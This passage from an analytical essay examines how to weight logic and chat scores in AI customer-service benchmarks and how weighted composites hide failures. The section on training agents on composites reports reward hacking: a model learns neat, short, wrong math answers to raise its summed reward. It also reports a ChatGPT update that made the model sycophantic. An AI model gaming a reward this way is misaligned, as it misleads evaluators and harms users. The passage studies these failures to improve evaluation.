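If the comparisons were perfectly consistent, each number in the matrix would be the ratio of two weights. This holds for the three attributes within humanity. Theme and specific questions each score 5 against recognisability and 1 against each other, so the three weights are in the ratio 5:5:1, or 45.5, 45.5 and 9.1 per cent of the category. The category has 4.1 per cent of the total weight, so the attributes get 1.9, 1.9 and 0.4 per cent of the total.

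The four categories are not consistent. Performance scores 7 against both humanity and affect, which implies that those two are equally important, yet affect scores 5 against humanity. AHP deals with this by finding a compromise. It treats the matrix as $A$ and looks for the weights $w$ that satisfy

$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest number for which a solution exists. With $n$ consistent criteria, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals $n$, and the further it rises above $n$, the more the judgements contradict each other. Here it is about 4.5 instead of 4, which the software reports as an inconsistency of 18.4 per cent. Radziwill and Benton consider values below 10 per cent ideal and say that values below 20 are often acceptable in practice.

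This check is the best argument for AHP because it can reveal inconsistencies in experts' answers, but it doesn't catch every mistake. In the example, the old chatbot beats the new one by 66.2 to 33.8, and Radziwill and Benton conclude that the company's efforts were in vain. But the final calculation reverses the two performance comparisons. In the invented data, the new bot handles unexpected input slightly better (91 to 93 per cent success, against 86 to 92) and always offers a suitable route to a human, while the old bot does so 80 per cent of the time. The calculation nevertheless gives the old bot most of the score for both. With these two comparisons corrected, the new bot wins by about 51 to 49.

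The inconsistency figure could not have revealed the error. Comparing two things takes a single judgement, and with no other judgement to contradict it, the inconsistency is always zero. The same holds for a composite with two axes. An expert who compares logic with chat gives one number, and AHP turns it into weights without any check. The usual answers are 3, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and 5, which gives 0.83 and 0.17. SAGE's weights of 0.8 and 0.2 require the in-between answer of 4.

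A deeper objection to AHP is that experts judge how important each criterion is, but are never asked how much a percentage point on one criterion should count against a point on another. In the chatbot example, the old bot detects the user's meaning in 85 to 90 per cent of cases and the new one in 82 to 86. This small difference becomes a judgement that the old bot is three times as good, which moves the final result by 23.8 points in its favour. The new bot's 20-point improvement in reaching a human would move the result by only 3.0 points, even with the direction corrected. Per percentage point of measured performance, detecting meaning therefore counts about 45 times as much as reaching a human, although its nominal weight is only 12 times as large. I doubt that any expert would endorse a ratio of 45 if asked about it directly.

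AHP is more useful for weighting the five dimensions within SAGE's chat score than for weighting the two overall scores, because five dimensions allow ten comparisons, enough for contradictions to show up. The experts should compare improvements of a stated size, such as a step from 3 to 9 marks on tone against the same step on clarity.

Experts also have to represent someone's interests. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address this openly in *SHIJIANBENCH*, a benchmark that tests AI investment advisers on simulated investors. It combines three scores for advisers that pass a compliance check. The investment score covers returns and control of losses, the business score covers value to the platform, such as keeping clients, and the content score covers the accuracy and personalisation of the advice. Gong and colleagues worked with experts in the field to write one set of weights for the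 investor and another for the platform, then averaged the two sets.

| Point of view | Investment | Business | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Platform | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, used for the ranking | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A reader who disagrees with the weights can see which ones they would change and recompute the result. Averaging the two sets of weights is still a decision about whose interests count. In the final score, 3.5 points of business value make up for one lost point of investment performance, but for an investor with the first set of weights, no amount of business value would make up for that loss. Averaging made little difference here, because the same two advisers came top under both sets of weights and under the average.

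A customer-service benchmark could do the same with the customer and the company. The two would sometimes disagree. For example, if an agent wrongly waives a penalty of 100, the agent has failed under the SOP, but the customer is delighted.

### Fitting weights to user satisfaction

An evaluator can estimate what users value from their own ratings instead of asking experts. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed a way to do this for spoken dialogue systems, and its method remains the classic alternative to stipulated weights. People use the system to carry out set tasks and then fill in a satisfaction survey. The evaluator measures how successful each conversation was and how much time and trouble it took the user, then finds the weights that best predict the survey answers.

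The formula for performance is

$$\text{Performance} = w_0\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - w_1\,\mathcal{N}(c_1) - \dots - w_n\,\mathcal{N}(c_n)$$

The symbol $\kappa$ stands for task success, measured as the agreement between the information exchanged and the correct answers, with an allowance for agreement by chance. Each of $c_1$ to $c_n$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. Since these quantities have different units, the function $\mathcal{N}$ puts them on a common scale. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how widely the values spread:

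$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x}$$

A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above average, whatever the original unit. Multiple linear regression finds the weights $w_0$ to $w_n$ that account for the most variation in satisfaction.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data from 16 users of two train-timetable agents. Agent A has the higher task success on average (0.83 against 0.66), but its users need 27 repair utterances per conversation and agent B's users only 10. The regression gives

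$$\text{Performance} = 0.40\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - 0.78\,\mathcal{N}(\text{repairs})$$

and accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. Agent B comes out ahead, with an average of 0.44 against −0.44, though the difference is not quite statistically significant. So the agent that is worse at the task wins because it is less tiresome to use.

The weights 0.40 and 0.78 are exchange rates between standard deviations, not between raw units. To get the rate in raw units, one divides each weight by its standard deviation:

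$$\text{raw exchange rate} = \frac{w_1 / \sigma_1}{w_2 / \sigma_2}$$

In the invented data, a drop in task success from 1 to 0.46 has the same effect as about ten additional repair utterances. Logic and chat scores would need the same conversion to raw units. Suppose the weights fitted to standardized scores were 0.8 for logic and 0.2 for chat, and the raw scores had standard deviations of 20 and 5 points. A raw logic point would then count as much as a raw chat point, but an evaluator who copied the fitted weights straight into SAGE's formula would make it count four times as much. It is simpler to run the regression on the raw scores, which already have the same nominal scale, and divide each coefficient by the sum of the two.

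### What the regressions found

Later studies applied the method to real users. Litman and Pan, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, had 20 novices each do four tasks with TOOT, a telephone system for finding trains. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used 219 conversations between 73 people and ELVIS, a system that let them listen to their email over the phone. An earlier study of ELVIS, *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* by Walker, Hindle and colleagues, covered 36 conversations with 12 users. In all three studies, satisfaction was the sum of a user's answers to questions about such things as ease, pace and willingness to use the system again.

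| Study | Fitted weights | Variation in satisfaction explained |
|---|---|---|
| Train timetables, 80 conversations | Speech recognition 0.45, task success 0.33, elapsed time −0.14 | 55% |
| Email, 219 conversations | Speech recognition 0.54, task success as the user saw it 0.27, rejected utterances 0.15, interruptions by the user −0.09 | 39% |
| Email, 36 conversations | Speech recognition 0.63, number of user turns −0.32 | 42% |

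The fits are moderate. In the larger email study, the four measures explained 39 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, and the rest came from something else, perhaps the users' moods and expectations. But the result was stable. Walker repeatedly fitted the weights to nine tenths of the conversations and tested them on the remaining tenth, where they explained 38 per cent of the variation, about the same as in the conversations used for fitting.

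None of these weights can be carried over to SAGE. A text benchmark doesn't involve speech recognition, and the nearest equivalent, understanding what the customer wants, belongs to the logic score. But several problems in these studies would also arise if someone fitted weights for logic and chat.

Task success has no weight in the smallest study. Its users completed the task in 33 of 36 conversations, so success varied too little to explain why some of them were happier than others. The zero weight does not show that users of an email system do not care about getting their email. Similarly, an evaluator who fitted weights to a group of agents that nearly all followed the SOP could get a weight close to zero for logic, and that weight would barely penalize a new agent that does not follow the SOP.

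In the larger email study, rejections have a surprisingly positive weight. A rejection occurs when the system is unsure what it heard and asks the user to try again, which few people enjoy. Yet with the other measures held constant, conversations with more rejections had happier users. This may be because a rejection is better than a misunderstanding, and the recognition score does not capture all of that benefit. The weight describes a pattern in the data and is not a judgement that rejections are good. This matters because Walker then used the fitted formula as the reward for training the system to choose between ways of conducting a conversation, and a formula that rewards rejections could in principle teach a system to reject more.

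Overlapping measures can also distort the weights. Litman and Pan cite a rule of thumb that this can happen when correlations are above 0.70. In the invented timetable data, the number of utterances dropped out of the formula, partly because its correlation with the number of repairs was 0.91. Users may well dislike long conversations, but the regression can't separate that from their dislike of repairs. SAGE's logic and chat scores probably overlap too, so an evaluator should remove compliance from the chat rubric before running a regression.

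Walker and colleagues also assume that success and cost contribute separately to satisfaction. They note that real data might contradict this, in which case the formula would need extra terms for combinations of the two. The assumption seems quite likely to fail in customer service. For example, a friendly tone that customers welcome when an agent grants a refund may infuriate them when it wrongly refuses one.

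### Whose satisfaction, and with what

The most serious problem for logical compliance is that customers cannot see most of it. Walker used users' own judgment of whether they had completed the task because it had predicted satisfaction better than an objective check in some earlier studies. That is sensible for a model of satisfaction. But in the bank example from *CXBench*, where one agent failed to tell the customer that the bank wanted written confirmation, the customer would probably have hung up satisfied. So would a customer whose agent skipped an identity check or invented a refund rule that sounded fair.

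Some breaches of the SOP please customers. An agent that grants refunds against the rules will have a lower logic score and happier customers, and with enough such cases, a regression of satisfaction on the two scores could give logic a negative weight. This method therefore tends to give too little weight to the rules that protect the company, other customers or the customer's own later interests, and using it alone to set the weights would be a mistake.

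Regression on customer satisfaction surveys is much better suited to setting the weights within the chat score. Customers notice whether a message is clear, warm or long-winded, and a regression could show whether tone should get 25 per cent of the weight and grammar 20. Walker and colleagues point out that the surveys can stop once the evaluator has fitted the weights, because the formula then predicts satisfaction from the other measures.

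It is less clear whether such a formula applies to other agents or tasks, and Walker and colleagues advise caution. Applying a formula fitted to new users to experienced ones is a particular concern. In the smaller email study, half the users had a version of the system that let them phrase requests freely and gave them little guidance. They rated how often they knew what they could say at 2.33 out of 5 after the first task and 3.67 after the third. Over the same three tasks, this version's performance score under the fitted formula rose from −0.27 to 0.125. If users' difficulties change this quickly, what annoys them probably changes too, and weights fitted to beginners may suit experts poorly. Beginners may be the right sample for customer service, since most people contact their phone company only now and then, but not for an agent that helps the same travel agents every day.

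The data are also hard to collect. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* that user studies take careful preparation, people's feedback is not always reliable, and a laboratory may not be comparable to the real world. SAGE has a more basic problem because its customers are language models. Researchers could ask them how satisfied they were, but a regression on their answers would show only what satisfies simulated customers.

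### Working from the cost of errors

The fourth method asks the exchange-rate question directly, by estimating what a lost point on each axis costs. Suppose each lost logic point costs $k_L$ and each lost chat point costs $k_C$. The total cost is

$$\text{Cost} = k_L (100 - L) + k_C (100 - C)$$

The agent with the lowest cost is the one with the highest $k_L L + k_C C$. Dividing both costs by their sum turns them into weights:

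$$w_L = \frac{k_L}{k_L + k_C}, \qquad w_C = \frac{k_C}{k_L + k_C}$$

In an invented example, a telephone company's agent handles 10,000 conversations a month. The company estimates from its records that a one-point drop in the average logic score causes 60 more cases a month to end in the wrong outcome. Each case costs 30 euros in refunds and corrections, or 1,800 euros in total, and handling complaints takes another 200 euros of staff time. If the average chat score drops by one point, 100 more customers a month write again because they did not understand the message. Each of these repeat contacts costs 4 euros, and the company loses another 100 euros in business from customers who leave.

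| | One lost logic point | One lost chat point |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | 60 × 30 = 1,800 | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| Further cost | 200 | 100 |
| Total, euros a month | 2,000 | 500 |
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A lost logic point costs this company four times as much as a lost chat point, so it would arrive at SAGE's weights. A company with different costs could need different weights. If each wrong outcome cost 60 euros instead of 30, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. If bad writing lost the company 1,000 euros a month in business instead of 100, they would be 0.59 and 0.41. Lost business affects the weights most in this example, and it is hard to estimate.

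Even a rough calculation like this has an advantage over the other methods because someone can check each number in it. For example, a manager who thinks 0.8 is too high has to say which cost is wrong.

The method's main weakness is that lost logic points do not all cost the same. Two of the turns scored earlier involve the unhappy customer who has a contract and a penalty of 100. An agent that mistakes her request for an enquiry, but still transfers her to a human, loses 10 logic points and costs the company almost nothing. An agent that reads everything correctly but changes the package anyway loses 20 points, and the customer gets a bill she should not have had. An average cost per point treats the second error as only twice as bad as the first. The cost estimates should therefore also guide the weights within the logic score. If nearly all the money depends on the action, it makes little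 sense for classification and path to make up 80 per cent of that score and the action only 20.

Averages also handle rare disasters badly. An agent might break a privacy rule once in 50,000 conversations, which hardly changes its average logic score, yet the resulting fine could cost the company more than all the agent's other errors combined. No weight on the average can account for that, so such rules need separate treatment.

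The calculation also requires deciding whose losses to count. When an agent wrongly charges a penalty, the customer pays and the company receives the money. A company that counts only its own losses could find this error profitable, at least until customers complain. Counting the customer's losses as well avoids that result. Gong and colleagues wrote down the investor's weights separately from the platform's for the same reason.

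For a customer-service agent, I would start with the cost of errors, because the weights should reflect it and customers don't see most of the damage from compliance failures. Experts can then check the resulting weights against real cases. Satisfaction surveys are most useful for weighting the parts of the chat score.

### Setting the weights before seeing the results

An evaluator who already knows the scores can usually find a plausible reason for weights that favour a particular model, and may do so without noticing. It is safest to set the weights before running any of the competing models.

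1. **Fix the scales.** Write down what 0 and 100 mean on each axis and how judges' marks become points. Take compliance out of the chat rubric at this stage, since removing it later changes the exchange rate.
2. **Name the decision and the people it affects.** Weights for choosing an agent that may issue refunds need not suit one that only answers questions.
3. **Estimate the cost of a lost point on each axis**, with a low and a high figure for anything uncertain. Do the same for the parts of the logic score.
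4. **Test the result on pairs of conversations.** Show experts one conversation with a logic score of 100 and a chat score of 50, and several with a logic score of 90 and better and better messages. If they find the two equally good when the second chat score reaches 90, their exchange rate is 4 to 1. If 70 is enough, it is 2 to 1, which gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. If they say that no message could make up for the error, a weighted sum is the wrong formula for that error.
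5. **Choose one pair of weights for the main ranking and a range that the evidence would also support**, such as 0.7 to 0.9 for logic.
6. **Record all of this with a date**: the weights and the range, the reasons, who took part, any disagreements, and the versions of the rubric and the judges. If someone later finds a good reason to change the weights, publish the ranking under both the old and the new ones.

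## How a weighted sum hides a failure

Well-chosen weights set how much each axis counts, but a high score on one axis can still make up for a failure on the other. Masking occurs when this happens and the failure isn't visible in the composite score.

### Why it can happen with any weights

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves that every weighted average can mask a failure. The paper is purely theoretical and concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the proof applies just as well to customer-service agents.

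Take two or more scores $q_1, \dots, q_K$, each between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k q_k$$

The claim is that for any score $q_j$ chosen as the critical one, there are two systems, A and B, such that A has the higher composite score and B has the higher $q_j$.

To prove this, let A score 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on all the others. Its composite is $S(A) = 1 - w_j$, which is more than zero because the other weights are positive. Now let B score $b$ on every dimension, where $0 < b < 1 - w_j$. The weights sum to 1, so $S(B) = b$. A therefore has the higher composite, although it scores 0 on the critical dimension and B scores more than 0.

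With weights of 0.8 for logic and 0.2 for chat, an agent with a logic score of 100 and a chat score of 0 has a composite of 80 and beats an agent that scores 79 on both. An agent with a logic score of 0 and a chat score of 100 has a composite of 20 and beats one that scores 19 on both.

Real agents are rarely this lopsided. In less extreme pairs, the agent with the lower logic score still ranks higher if its lead on chat is more than four times its deficit on logic. No agent can lead by more than 100 chat points, so a chat lead can never outweigh a logic deficit of 25 points or more. But a lead of just over 25 logic points is enough to hide a complete failure on chat.

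If the logic weight is $w$ (at least 0.5), both limits equal $100(1-w)/w$. That is 67 logic points at a weight of 0.6 and 11 at 0.9. Raising the weight to 0.9 therefore protects better against hidden logic failures, but a lead of just over 11 logic points can then hide an agent's worthless messages.

The 27 models that Shi and colleagues tested in SAGE form 351 pairs. In 29 pairs, the model with the higher composite has the lower logic score, and in 60 it has the lower chat score. The largest logic deficit in these pairs is 2.62 points, where Gemini-2.5-Pro (composite 66.90) scores below GPT-4.1 (66.79). The largest chat deficit is 13.35 points, between DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.1, whose nearly equal composites were discussed earlier.

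A deficit of 2.62 logic points is small. When whole models are compared, weights of 0.8 for logic and 0.2 for chat keep logic failures fairly visible. The failures that stay hidden are mainly those in chat and those that the logic score itself hides.

### A fall on the light axis

In SAGE's property-service scenario, residents ask about fees, repairs and noise. Shi and colleagues describe it as a test of coordination and "emotional management", so how the agent talks to angry residents matters a great deal.

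| Customers | Logic | Chat | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 64.4 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Weakly hostile | 60.3 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Hostile | 68.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |

The chat score falls by 7.9 points from cooperative to hostile customers, but the composite rises by 1.9. The lower chat score takes only 1.6 points off the composite, while the higher logic score adds 3.5. A two-point rise in the logic score would have cancelled the fall in chat. A manager who saw only the last column would conclude that the agents cope best with hostile residents, and would have no reason to read those transcripts.

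This happens in more than one scenario. Each of the six scenarios has two steps up in hostility, from cooperative to weakly hostile and from there to hostile, which makes 12 steps in all. The composite moves in the same direction as the logic score in all 12 steps but in the opposite direction to the chat score in six, so it is no better than chance at showing whether the messages improved. The change in chat is tiny in some of those six steps, but not in all of them. At the first step, chat improves by 6.4 points in logistics while the composite drops by 18.3, and chat falls by 3.0 points in telecom while the composite rises by 3.3.

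### Weights inside weights

The logic score is itself a weighted sum, so it can hide failures even before the chat score is added. When the weights are multiplied, the action counts for only 16 per cent of the composite score, against 20 per cent for chat. An agent that reads the customer perfectly, lists the right stages and writes a flawless message but takes the wrong action scores 84 for that turn, well above the best model's average.

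The published sub-scores are enough to recalculate the average composite for each scenario.

| Scenario | Turns with the right action (%) | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Online education | 43.0 | 67.0 |
| E-commerce refund | 29.5 | 66.9 |
| Telecom package | 58.7 | 65.9 |
| Property service | 57.1 | 64.0 |
| Airline refund | 29.4 | 61.1 |
| Logistics delivery | 32.3 | 59.6 |

The e-commerce refund scenario has one of the two highest composite scores, 66.9, yet the models take the right action in only 29.5 per cent of turns there, about half the rate in the telecom scenario. Reading the customer correctly, where the models average 88, contributes 28.2 of the 66.9 points, more than any other component. This is another example of the execution gap, which the weights almost completely hide.

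Right actions contribute 4.7 of the composite's 66.9 points. If the models had never taken the right action on a refund and their other scores had stayed the same, the composite would still have been 62.2. That is higher than the actual composites for airline refunds and logistics.

This is easy to overlook because each set of weights looks reasonable on its own. Giving procedure 80 per cent of the total sounds strict, and giving the action 20 per cent of the procedure score sounds like a modest share for the last of several steps. Readers have to multiply the two to see that the action counts for only 16 per cent of the total, so a wrong refund lowers the total score less than a worthless message does. Anyone who publishes nested weights should therefore also publish each item's share of the total.

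### Averaging over turns

SAGE scores the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and last turns of a conversation. If those five turns count equally, a wrong action in one of them lowers the conversation's score by a fifth of 16 points, or 3.2.

Suppose one agent writes flawless messages in all five scored turns and takes the right action in the first four, but wrongly charges a penalty in the last. A second agent takes the right action every time but writes rather stiffly, and gets a chat score of 80 in every turn.

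| Agent (invented) | Scored turns 1–4 | Last turn | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong charge at the end, perfect messages | 100 | 84 | 96.8 |
| Right throughout, stiff messages | 96 | 96 | 96.0 |

If the first agent did this to every customer, it would fail all of them and still rank above the second agent. The average gives every turn equal weight, but the customer often gets the refund or the bill in the last turn.

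Scoring only some of the turns adds to the problem. In a conversation of 18 turns, 13 go unscored. If the agent makes a false statement at turn 12 and corrects itself by turn 15, or changes the subject, the composite score may not change.

Adding units always dilutes a single error in this way, even if the critical units have extra weight. In one of Lonkar's examples, software reads an amount of 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. Suppose this is the only error on an invoice with 20 equally weighted fields. The score is 95 per cent. If the amount counts five times as much as each other field, the score drops to 79 per cent, which looks more like a warning. But on an invoice with 100 fields, the same error with the same weighting leaves the score at 95 per cent again. Lonkar concludes that even a score weighted by severity needs separate error rates for critical fields alongside it.

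SAGE's fixed weights prevent one form of this dilution, since the action keeps its 16 per cent however many classification fields an SOP has. But adding fields reduces the penalty for misreading each one. A single mistake lowers the composite by 8 points when there are four fields and by 4 when there are eight, whether the field is important, like the customer's mood, or hardly matters.

### Near-total failure on one axis

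The voice agents in EVA-Bench show how a weighted sum can rank a system that fails almost completely on one axis. Bogavelli and colleagues do not add accuracy and experience together, but weighting the accuracy pass rates at 0.8 and the experience pass rates at 0.2 would give the following ranking of six of the 12 systems.

| Rank | System | Accuracy passes (%) | Experience passes (%) | Composite |
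|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 48.7 |
| 2 | Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 + Sonic 3 | 50.4 | 0.7 | 40.5 |
| 3 | Scribe + Gemini-3-Flash + Conversational v3 | 49.0 | 2.4 | 39.7 |
| 4 | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 29.2 | 58.9 | 35.1 |
| 5 | Gemini-3-Flash + Gemini-3.1-Flash-TTS | 43.1 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| 8 | Whisper + Qwen3.5-27B + Voxtral | 20.5 | 27.3 | 21.9 |

A weighted sum can hide a failure and still rank the right system first, as this composite does. GPT-Realtime-1.5 is nearly as accurate as the Nova-3 system and far better to talk to, and it wins by eight points at these weights.

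Second place is harder to defend, because more than 99 per cent of that system's calls failed the experience test. Its composite of 40.5 suggests a system that is only somewhat worse than the leader all round. The fifth-place system failed the test on all 1,065 of its calls, yet it scored 12.6 points more than the Whisper system, which gave more than a quarter of its callers an acceptable experience. A company that could not use the top system, perhaps because of the price, would pick the second, which nearly every caller would find hard to bear.

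Pass rates at least show the failure on the experience axis. Averaging the three parts of the experience score would have hidden it there too. The Nova-3 system has means of 0.28 for turn-taking, 0.84 for conciseness and 0.74 for progression, and the Whisper system has 0.56, 0.69 and 0.61. Both average 0.62, but Nova-3 passes 0.7 per cent of its calls and Whisper passes 27.3 per cent. Bogavelli and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each part because, they write, simple averaging "can mask major failures on individual metrics".

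The gap between pass rates and averages depends partly on where the cut-offs are. With a lower cut-off for turn-taking, more of the slow calls would pass. But five seconds of silence before a reply still makes for a bad telephone conversation, even if the reply is short and relevant, and an average lets the good marks for the reply make up for the silence.

### Whether ranking is a good enough excuse

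Defenders of composites can answer that a composite is meant to rank systems, not to certify that any of them is safe to use. Lonkar partly agrees that the proof does not make composites useless. In Lonkar's view, a composite may rank systems once someone has established that they are all acceptable, but it cannot be used to establish that.

The qualification matters because the proof is about a ranking in which the system that is worse on the critical dimension ranks first. Saying "this is only a ranking" does not help if the ranking includes systems that nobody should use, as the EVA-Bench example does. The defence holds if three conditions are met.

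- Every system in the ranking is already good enough on each axis, and on any single item, such as the action, that could do serious harm by itself.
- The exchange rate is one that the company would accept across the differences that remain. A company may well accept two fewer logic points in return for ten more chat points, without accepting 20 fewer for 100 more.
- The reader wants to choose one system from the list, and does not also use the number as a pass mark or to track a system over time.

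When all three hold, letting a strong axis make up for a weak one is the purpose of the composite rather than a defect. Shi and colleagues suggest that MiniMax-M2.1's human-like style can "occasionally compensate for minor procedural deviations" in how users see the service, which is sensible for minor deviations. A customer who gets a clear and friendly explanation may not mind that the agent checked two things in the wrong order, but the same explanation would not make up for charging a penalty the customer did not owe.

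Teams rarely keep their use of composites within these limits. A team that launches any agent scoring above 70 is treating the composite as proof that the agent is fit to launch. The turn scored by hand earlier, in which the agent charges an unhappy customer instead of transferring them, would pass with 71. A team that compares this month's composite with last month's is using it to detect new failures, and the property-service scores show how it can miss them.

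In the SAGE paper, Shi and colleagues report the logic and chat scores beside every composite, so a careful reader can find most of the failures described here. But they go too far in writing that the weighted combination itself helps with "the precise diagnosis of model defects". Diagnosis has to come from the separate scores, because adding them up removes the information it needs.

### When developers train an agent on the composite

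So far the composite has only measured existing agents. If developers also train an agent to raise the composite, the training can produce masking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and the training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers who care about several qualities often train on a weighted sum of the scores, with fixed weights.

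Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics problems in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with equally weighted rewards for answering correctly, using the required format and keeping to a length limit. The table gives its average scores on three sets of test problems before and after training. The last row shows the scores for their own method, which adjusts the weights during training.

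| Training | Correct | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Weights adjusted during training | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

With fixed weights, the composite score rose by 29 points while the model got much worse at mathematics. On the hardest set, the share of correct answers fell from 26.0 to 6.8 per cent. Someone who used the composite score to choose between the two trained models would pick the one that answered 37.5 per cent correctly over the one that answered 60.7 per cent correctly.

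Yuan and colleagues traced how this happened. A neat, short, wrong answer earns two of the three points, and a model can learn to be neat and short much faster than it can learn mathematics. Between the 35th and 40th training steps, the average reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the share of correct answers fell from 26 to 9 per cent. Recovery was then difficult because most of the model's attempts at a problem were wrong in the same way, which left few correct ones for training to reinforce. Each of the three rewards measured something worthwhile, but adding them together allowed gains in neatness and brevity to outweigh the loss of correct answers.

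The same fixed weights did not cause the same harm in a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B. Its share of correct answers rose from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent, though adjusted weights raised it further, to 18.6 per cent. The share was so low at the start that it could not have fallen far. So training on a weighted sum doesn't always damage the most important skill.

Giving that skill more weight would at least have exposed the problem in the table above. With a weight of 0.8 for correct answers and 0.1 for each of the others, the composite would have fallen from 52.9 to 48.9. During training, however, a heavier weight may not have the intended effect. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that if one goal is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights are.

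Liu and colleagues also describe how a common training method loses information after the rewards are summed. The method compares attempts at the same task only with each other and rescales the differences. Suppose a task has two goals worth one point each, and there are two attempts at it. If the attempts earn 0 and 1, the training signals are −0.71 and +0.71. If they earn 0 and 2, the signals are the same, so training reinforces an attempt that met both goals no more than one that met only one.

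In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) report a case in which giving a criterion more weight lowered its score. They trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into flowcharts, and scored the flowcharts for syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. A Llama model reached a syntax score of 0.926 with equal weights, but only 0.662 with three times the weight on syntax.

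This result needs some caution. Rombach and colleagues tested two mathematically identical versions of equal weighting, and the Llama model's syntax scores were 0.926 and 0.869. When they skipped an earlier stage of training, the same two versions gave 0.664 and 0.839. Differences that large suggest that luck plays a considerable part in any single training run. For a Qwen model, tripling the weight on readability did raise readability, from 0.923 to 0.946. The results show that developers cannot count on a heavier weight to improve the axis it applies to, but they do not show that it usually makes that axis worse.

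The evidence closest to customer service comes from *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026), which trained two versions of a live support agent to answer questions about a bank's referral programme. The reward for one version included a measure of how closely its answers matched the way human staff usually reply. In a nine-day trial, each version answered questions from about 3,800 real customers.

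| | Reward with style matching | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an unsupported claim or broken rule, in offline tests (%) | 23.5 | 8.6 |
| Conversations closed without a human (%) | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| Conversations with a critical error, by expert review (%) | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The version trained on style won 74.2 per cent of the decided comparisons in which a judge assessed how well the answers matched the staff's usual replies, but it also made more serious errors and passed more customers on to human staff. The final reward multiplies its main parts instead of adding them, so this result does not directly test a weighted sum. It does show that an agent can score better on a measure of conversation while getting worse at the job, and that developers may not find out until real customers use it.

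Adding a new signal to an existing reward can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* discusses an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the model too eager to please. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping this behaviour in check. A weighted sum makes this easy to do by accident. If the logic score has a weight of 0.8 and the chat score 0.2, adding a third score with a weight of 0.25 cuts the logic score's share of the total weight from 80 to 64 per cent, even though its own weight is unchanged.

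Shi and colleagues do not train an agent on SAGE's composite, but an agent trained on it could gain some points easily. If a model with average scores listed every stage of the SOP in every turn, that alone would raise its composite from 64.1 to 74.6, above all 27 models in the benchmark, without improving the outcome for any customer. They also propose using SAGE to generate conversations for training other models. A developer who kept only the turns with a composite above 80 would still train the next model on some turns in which the agent did everything well except the action.

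## Testing whether a ranking depends on the weights

Shi and colleagues publish one ranking, for weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Their table also gives each model's logic and chat scores, so readers can work out how much of the ranking would stay the same under other weights. This involves finding the weights at which systems swap places, measuring how much each score contributes to the differences between systems, trying other scales, and comparing the gaps with the noise. Evaluators can do this in a spreadsheet for any table of two scores and publish the results next to the ranking.

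### Step 1: find the break-even weights

A system that leads another on both axes ranks higher at every weight, so the weights matter only when each system leads on one axis. Suppose A is better at chat by $\Delta C$ points and B is better at logic by $\Delta L$ points. With a logic weight of $w$, A's composite minus B's is

$$(1 - w)\,\Delta C - w\,\Delta L$$

This is zero at the break-even weight

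$$w^* = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C + \Delta L}$$

Below $w^*$, A ranks higher, and above it, B does.

The models ranked second, third and fourth in SAGE show that a small change in the weights can reverse a ranking. They date from 2025 and are used here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Model | Logic | Chat | Composite at 0.80 | Composite at 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.10 | 77.38 | 71.56 | 71.34 |
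| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.27 | 71.89 | 71.39 | 71.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.08 | 68.11 | 71.29 | 71.41 |

Sonnet leads Gemini by 5.49 points on chat and trails it by 1.17 on logic. Gemini leads DeepSeek by 3.78 on chat and trails it by 0.81 on logic. The break-even weights are

$$\frac{5.49}{5.49 + 1.17} = 0.824, \qquad \frac{3.78}{3.78 + 0.81} = 0.824$$

Sonnet and DeepSeek also swap at 0.824, so the whole order reverses at almost the same weight. This is because the three models happen to lie almost on a straight line, along which the chat score falls by about 4.7 points for each extra logic point. Anyone who thinks a logic point is worth four chat points should therefore prefer Sonnet, while anyone who thinks it is worth five should prefer DeepSeek. Shi and colleagues give a one-sentence reason for their weights, which doesn't help to choose between four and five.

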